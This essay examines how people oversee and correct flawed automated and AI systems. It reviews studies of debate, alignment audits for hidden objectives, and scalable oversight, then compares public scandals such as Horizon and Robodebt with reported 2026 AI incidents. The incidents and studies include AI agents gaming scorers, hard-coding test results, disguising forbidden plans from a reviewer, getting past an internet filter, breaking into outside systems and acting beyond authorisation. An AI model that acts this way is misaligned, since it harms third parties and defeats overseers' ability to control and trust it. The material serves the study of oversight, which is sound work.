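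In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without a secret text, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In five experiments with 507 people in all, participants chose the statement they thought was true, read an exchange and chose again.

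People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who heard from a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because people had to choose between two statements, these figures also give an approval ratio, which is how often they accepted false statements relative to true ones. For people who read a debate, it fell from 1.42 to 0.74. Debate therefore helped misled reviewers filter out some false statements, but their final score was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

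Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when people judged in panels and the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting. Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a different question about the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Carrying over what was learned matters for embedded objectives because a director who learns that one letter is misleading also needs to recognise the next misleading letter.

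Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not do significantly better. When identical judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, but the pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. An office that replaces its human judge with an AI therefore can't assume it will get the same benefit from debate.

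### Audits for hidden objectives

Critics and debaters examine a particular answer or design, whereas an auditor tries to find out what a system is pursuing. The auditor forms a hypothesis about the system's objective, then tests the system in a situation where that objective would make it behave unusually. The difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis, since confirming one is often easy. For example, anyone who suspects that a chatbot favours one country can ask it the same policy questions about several countries.

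Researchers practise finding hidden objectives through auditing games, in which one team plants an objective in a model and others search for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was related to reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in the measure that decides its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent did worse, solving the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many copies of the agent and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

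Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such results depend on the planted objective. They created 56 versions of a language model with 14 hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. Another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

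Even by this generous standard, the investigator succeeded only 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another AI to generate many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But on the models that the researchers had trained most effectively to keep their secret, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool helped much.

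Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and still missed the answer. One model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected results. A tool for inspecting models' internals showed the investigator features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for hard-coding. Another tool provided summaries of earlier conversations. Investigators who read these questioned the model about a third as often as investigators without them, and did slightly worse overall.

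Audits have had more success with systems that don't hide what they are doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. This is a good result, but the test covered only five models.

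The tenants' office differs from both cases. Anyone can read the fourteen-day rule in the case software, but an auditor who doesn't know what the city wants won't see it as a flaw. Planted objectives allow a fair test because the researchers already know which behaviour is wrong. In a real institution, people may disagree about what counts as wrong or may never have written it down.

### Using AI to repair AI

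Shulman and Davidson predicted that people would use AI to make better-aligned AI, and researchers can now test a limited version of this prediction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to train the model, tried it for about half an hour and saw the resulting scores. It could keep making new attempts for up to 48 hours.

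The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then asked 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on proposals, which covered seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements were also partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

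Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to Shulman's prediction. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results support the optimists where somebody has already identified and measured a fault. The agents need a score they can try to raise, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may have no test. The agents also needed several different tests, because improvements from optimising a single test did not carry over to others. An AI team could probably improve the tenants' office if the director also scored it on working boilers, heating costs and interviews with former tenants, but the agents in this experiment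 did not have to discover what to measure.

Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But the reviewer that confirmed each case was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and the count includes only cheating that the monitors noticed. The monitors also read the agents' written reasoning, in which some agents stated their plans openly. They would have less evidence from a system whose reasoning was harder to follow.

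### Who checks the reviewer

If the director can't evaluate the design, she may not be able to evaluate a second AI that reviews it either. One proposed solution is a chain in which people use a weak AI they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. Once they trust that one, they use it to oversee an even stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's Elo lead in that game, so an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

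The researchers also estimated how skill at each game depends on general ability. They then calculated the success rate of the best possible chain when the final system's general ability was 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
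| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Errors also add up across steps. If a chain has five steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time.

These figures come from simple games with older models that the researchers had instructed to deceive, so they aren't forecasts for real institutions. In every game except backdoor code, additional ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. Even in that game, more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at disguising them. An office can also avoid a large gap in ability by choosing a reviewer as capable as the designer, but there would still be a gap between the reviewer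 and the director.

But a capable reviewer may share the designer's blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI judges to mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because more accurate models tended to resemble the judges, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

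In one case, a judge from the Qwen family of models marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Using a different company's model as the judge may not solve this, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues' evidence on shared errors fits this finding. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that AI-generated research could contain errors that both people and AI reviewers would miss.

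Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 20% do.

A reviewer can also fail by raising too many alarms. In Christiano's 2021 story, people who look into a warning can ask two kinds of AI auditor. Ordinary auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Neither answer depends on whether a problem exists, so people learn nothing from asking.

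Sheshadri and colleagues found a small-scale version of this. One of their tools altered a model's internal workings and was meant to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time pursuing these, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The director can find out whether her adviser has either problem, without understanding how it works, by testing it on designs whose flaws she already knows. Suppose she gives it 100 rules, 20 of which she has deliberately made harmful. If it flags 16 of the harmful rules and 8 of the sound ones, it passes 20% of the harmful rules and 90% of the sound ones. Its approval ratio is 0.22, so it filters well. An adviser that flagged 19 harmful rules and 76 sound ones would catch more flaws, but its ratio would be 1 because it would pass 5% of each kind.

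However often the director repeats the test, she can plant only flaws that she or somebody else has thought of, and a reviewer that finds those may still miss others. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training.

### When advice gives the director real authority

An AI adviser gives the director real authority only if its advice improves her decisions. For that, it needs evidence that is independent of the flawed measure. If the case software records only closures and reply dates, even a perfectly truthful AI can't tell her how many flats are cold. It might usefully suggest that she find out, but somebody would still have to visit the flats.

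She also needs reasons that she can check, so the adviser has to turn what Aghion and Tirole call soft information into hard information. If the adviser only tells her "This letter will harm tenants", she has the same problem of trust that she had with the original design. If it gives her a list of 20 tenants who stopped replying after they received the letter, she can investigate. She may have to accept that some faults are impossible to show this way, and decide in advance whether to reject designs that depend on claims nobody can check.

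In choosing an adviser, she should test for both missed flaws and false alarms, and prefer one whose mistakes differ from those of the system that designed the office. Another company's model may help. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. She should also avoid training the adviser on whether she likes its reports, or it may learn to play down risks, as the popular AI systems do in Davidson's scenario.

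Finally, she needs the time and the incentive to use what she learns. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people achieve, because an organisation may have good monitoring tools but leave them unused to save money or time. If the mayor still judges the director by her closure rate, a truthful adviser will tell the director that correcting the flaw will make her figures worse. She may then leave the fourteen-day rule in place, even though she understands the office much better than before.

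## What happened when institutions ran flawed automated systems

Officials in real institutions have acted much like the invented director who hears about the fourteen-day rule from a truthful adviser and leaves it in place. In each of the four cases below, a public body had full legal power over an automated process that was harming people, and it received complaints or warnings while this was happening. The harm continued for between two and about twenty years. These cases count against the third step of the pessimistic argument, that people fix the harm they can see.

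### Four systems and what was wrong with them

In about September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Faults in the software sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had never happened. The Post Office treated the losses as real, made the postmasters who ran the branches repay them, and prosecuted many for dishonesty. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), courts across the United Kingdom probably convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Families have attributed 13 suicides to the false losses, and the inquiry considers a connection a real possibility.

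Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Australian law sets benefits by what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax records that often gave only a total for a longer period. If a person did not explain a mismatch, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next six. The software spreads her income over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and calculates that she was overpaid benefits in fortnights when she earned nothing.

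Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar assumption with MiDAS, a system it began using in October 2013 to find mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. According to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, and it sent the worker a questionnaire when the result conflicted with a claim. If the worker didn't reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The worker then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

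In the Netherlands, parents receive a childcare allowance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who could not document every payment. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. A parliamentary committee titled its 2020 report on this *Unprecedented Injustice*. From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to choose which claims to examine. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used nationality as a risk factor, and that officials examining a selected claim could not see why the model had chosen it.

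The Dutch risk model was the only part of these systems that learned from data. Horizon was conventional accounting software, and the rest were fixed rules that people had written and could read. Even in the Dutch case, most of the financial damage came from the repayment rule, which would have ruined families no matter how the authority had selected them.

Horizon also differs from the others in that its intended purpose, keeping accurate accounts, was right, but the software failed at it. Robodebt and MiDAS had software faults too, but averaging and treating silence as guilt were flaws in their objectives. Both were part of the design, so error-free code would have reproduced them. The Post Office added a similar flaw to Horizon's software faults when it built its contracts, audits and prosecutions on the assumption that the data were right.

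| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Conventional software | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, with a learned model to select cases | Fixed rules |
| What it pursued or assumed | A recorded loss is a real loss | Savings; people earn the same amount every fortnight | Strict recovery; a parent who can't prove every cost is owed nothing | Fraud findings; a mismatch without a reply is fraud |
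| Scale of harm | About 1,000 convictions; 14,000 people compensated so far | 381,000 people wrongly paid back over A$750 million | About 26,000 parents, by an early official estimate | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud |
| Who noticed first | Some Fujitsu staff, before installation | Officials and government lawyers, in 2014 | Parents and their advisers | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Time until it stopped | About 13 years to the end of Post Office prosecutions, 20 to the decisive judgment | More than four years | More than ten years | About two years |
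| What forced the change | A lawsuit by 555 claimants, after years of press reports | A case in the Federal Court | Journalists, two members of parliament and a reversal by the highest administrative court | A federal lawsuit and press reports |

The scale of harm is uncertain in every case. The New Daily (2023) gives a figure of 381,000 for Robodebt, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that postmasters had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026.

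### Harm that the victims could see

Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon reached their branches. They knew something was wrong but could seldom prove it. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser explained why in a High Court judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has republished. Horizon did not alert postmasters to its faults, and some faults went undiscovered for years. Postmasters could see transaction logs for only six weeks, later extended to 60 days. Only the audit data recorded which keys someone had pressed, and the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which charged for it.

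The Post Office was not much better placed to find the cause. The experts on both sides agreed that it relied on Fujitsu to say whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu kept no full record of how many complaints had turned out to be bugs, and the codes it used to close investigations were inaccurate. In one case, a fault doubled a foreign currency discrepancy, and Fujitsu blamed user error. An executive who had asked for the number of faulty accounts would have received a reassuring but unreliable figure. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the Post Office had formal authority over Horizon, but Fujitsu had much of the real authority.

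But managers also chose not to investigate. On 1 July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's account of one postmaster's case. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review, but later that day he wrote to the same staff, "Can you stand down on this please?" Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for the decision. That month the board received a strategy paper describing the Post Office's IT as not fit for purpose, while the Post Office's solicitors told the claimants that its investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches.

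Fujitsu repaired many bugs. By 2019 the experts agreed that the current version of Horizon was relatively robust, partly because the Post Office had found faults in live use and had them fixed, although the inquiry has since warned that this view may no longer be fully justified. One repair shows how system problems can be mistaken for human error. Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system, so their sales did not reach Horizon automatically. The Post Office issued lottery corrections worth about £22.8 million in 2007. The total had fallen to £4.5 million by 2011, and it fell below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office automated the transfer. Automation therefore can't explain the whole drop, but Fraser's judgment treats it as the repair of a deficiency in Horizon rather than a remedy for carelessness by postmasters.

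The third premise is therefore half right about Horizon. People fixed the bugs they found, much as people do in Christiano's stories. But none of these fixes changed the assumption that a shortfall was the postmaster's fault. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office for practical purposes "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Robodebt's flaw was much easier to understand. Averaging misstates the income of people who work irregular hours, and officials saw this before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, acting head of a policy branch in the Department of Social Services, wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation". The department's own lawyers raised the same problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Mason's email and describes a colleague in another department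 who worried that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or outside groups.

Their warning did not reach the ministers who gave the final approval. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 that the law would have to change. He agreed that they should develop the scheme and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Cabinet had full legal power to refuse, but the description it approved no longer mentioned the flaw.

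The figures also made the scheme look good. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. A false debt that someone paid counted as a saving just as a true one did, so only a separate check of the debts would have told them apart. Officials used to do such checks by hand, reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asking employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible.

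Robodebt's letters were confusing, like the one from the tenants' office. Staff left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme asked some of them to account for earnings from five years earlier.

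Michigan's agency later reviewed 62,784 findings of fraud. The MiDAS software had made 40,195 of them by itself, and about 85% of those were wrong. People had taken some part in the other 22,589, and about 44% of those were still wrong. Human involvement may explain the lower error rate, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

People could understand the designs in all four cases, and in three of them the central rule was short and simple. The pessimists' first premise, that people cannot evaluate AI-made designs, therefore explains little of what went wrong. An AI reviewer that pointed out the averaging rule would have told the Australian government what its own lawyers had already said. Motives and the handling of information explain more. The four cases therefore count against the view that better explanations are enough, but they are weak evidence about institutions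 whose leaders want to find their mistakes.

### Who forced the corrections

In all four cases, people outside the responsible institution did most to stop the harm, though it took them a long time. Computer Weekly first exposed the Horizon scandal in 2009 with the stories of seven postmasters, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office's head of legal sent the magazine a threatening letter in 2015. That year the Post Office also dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had appointed to investigate, and went on to spend more than £100 million fighting the postmasters' claims.

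Courts had a mixed record. British criminal courts convicted postmasters for more than a decade on the kind of evidence that Fraser later found unreliable. English law helped the prosecution by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reinterpreting the law in October 2019. The parliamentary committee blamed the administrative courts, as well as officials, ministers and parliament, for failing to protect parents.

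Australian tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but their decisions did not stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight agencies. A tribunal that cancels one person's debt leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish important first-instance decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. Officials could then use the individual decisions as evidence about the rule.

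The 555 claimants in the successful Horizon lawsuit pooled evidence in this way. Together they could compare their stories, hire an expert and examine thousands of Fujitsu's internal records, while a defendant on her own had only a till roll and her word to challenge a national computer system. The Post Office's own expert then accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", as the Law Gazette reported.

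Most of the convicted postmasters still had criminal records four years after Fraser's judgment. According to Lloyd, the fight for justice "accelerated dramatically" after ITV broadcast a television drama about it in January 2024. That May, Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of the convictions at once. In Australia, the government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced the averaged debts to zero. By then, the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism for about three years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

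Michigan may have corrected its system much faster partly because the penalties were so large. Workers billed for several times what they had received had good reason to find a lawyer, whereas MiDAS might still be running if it had wrongly taken only $20 from each of them. A civil rights group and a trade union helped some of the workers sue in federal court in April 2015, and within months the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone.

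### The cases that nobody can list

Any list of scandals contains only flaws that somebody found. It can show that institutions sometimes ignore obvious harm for years, but not how often they do so, because problems that officials fix in a week rarely lead to an inquiry. Leaving out those quick fixes makes institutions look worse than they are. An unknown number of flaws also remain hidden, and their absence from the list makes institutions look better than they are.

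The time it took to stop each system is also misleading, as the recorded lifetimes of security flaws may be. Suppose flaws last 50 years on average and people find and remove them at a constant rate. After 20 years, people will have removed about a third of the original flaws, and the removed flaws will have lasted only about nine years on average. A historian who studied only the removed flaws would conclude that institutions correct themselves about five times faster than they do.

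Before 2024, a list of flawed Post Office systems would probably have included Horizon but not Capture, an earlier system that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. In 2024, after Horizon had become a national scandal, a report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too. The government opened a compensation scheme for Capture users in 2025, and in October 2026 it announced an investigation into other software from before Horizon.

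### The pauses of 2026

AI companies responded to some failures of their systems in 2026 much faster than these public bodies had. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, and that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

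Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident on 9 September.

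OpenAI's first round of controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

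Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. The decision is better evidence for the optimists than the pauses are, because no outside victim had to complain first. OpenAI tested for the fault, acted on the result, and gave up revenue while its competitors were still releasing models.

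These companies had several advantages over the director of the tenants' office. An intrusion is sudden and leaves logs, and Hugging Face had its own security team and no reason to keep quiet. OpenAI trained the agents, ran the test and could stop both, so unlike the Post Office, it didn't depend on a supplier to diagnose the problem. It also knew that regulators and the press would treat a second intrusion more severely. Even so, a victim reported the Hugging Face attack first, and Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after its earliest incident.

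### Did the companies correct an objective?

A company can stop a model from breaking into computers without changing whatever led it to try. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the Hugging Face attack in a *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they broke in to get a better score, and the flaw in their objective was that they pursued the score further than OpenAI wanted. A stronger barrier between the agents and the internet would prevent the next intrusion but wouldn't correct that flaw.

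Later tests give some reason to suspect this. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters on dangerous cyber activity switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web (September 2026), reports that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At least in that version, the model still had the tendency when the filters were off. But the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it begins, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from a greater willingness to attack.

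OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to correcting an objective, because the fault concerned a general disposition to stay within one's authority rather than a single forbidden act. OpenAI noticed the fault and did not release the model to the public. It passed the first of the four tests of correctability, and it had an acceptable alternative in the model already on sale. Finding the cause in training and removing it would take longer. Until then, the next model may have the same fault.

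OpenAI also shelved the model over a flaw it had learned to measure, whereas it had no launch test for the flattery in GPT-4o. The events of 2026 suggest that a leading AI company will act quickly, even at some loss to itself, when a flaw produces intrusions, logs and failed tests. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a flaw that leaves customers satisfied.

They also show little about objectives already in use outside the laboratory. OpenAI can pause a training run in an afternoon, but that will not change the rules a city has already adopted on a model's advice. The city would have to find the objectives built into those rules itself, and it may be no better at this than the Australian government was.

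### What auditors and embedded evaluators add

In all four public cases, the people in charge already had the power to stop the system, so more power would have made little difference. Several newer arrangements instead give outsiders a right to inspect. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An auditor doesn't work for the person whose figures would suffer, unlike the reviewers inside an institution who carry out legally required human review of individual decisions.

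A right to audit does little if a company can hire the auditor most likely to approve. A register helps with this by letting the public see who claims to be an auditor and giving auditors a reputation to lose. Neither measure specifies what an auditor should look for, and an auditor may adopt the flawed target as the standard, as the actuaries who evaluated the hospital software did.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for their technical quality, their fairness and their effect on the people who use them. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. These powers are closer to what such an office needs. An expert who read the averaging rule would have found the flaw in minutes. To find the flaw in a rule that an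 AI system had chosen because it raised the closure rate, she would also need to know what the system had been rewarded for and have evidence from the tenants.

Embedded evaluators go further than periodic auditors because they work inside a lab while it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit evaluators from outside organisations. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could see a reward signal before it shaped a model, and could hear from staff uneasy about a result. That would help with tracing, where outsiders are usually weakest, because someone who sees only the finished model has to infer its objective from its behaviour, as the teams in auditing games do.

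But these evaluators would depend on the company's cooperation, at least while the commitment is voluntary. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Australia's Ombudsman had legal powers over the departments that ran Robodebt, but the Royal Commission still found the Ombudsman's scrutiny ineffective. The Commission recommended legally requiring departments to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and strengthening the Ombudsman's power to obtain information.

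The Post Office had also once let in outside investigators, accountants from Second Sight. They examined individual cases and began to find fault with how the Post Office had handled them. The Post Office then ended their appointment, which it had the formal authority to do. An evaluator inside an AI laboratory would be better protected if someone other than the laboratory paid her, if she could publish her findings, and if the laboratory had to explain publicly why it dismissed her.
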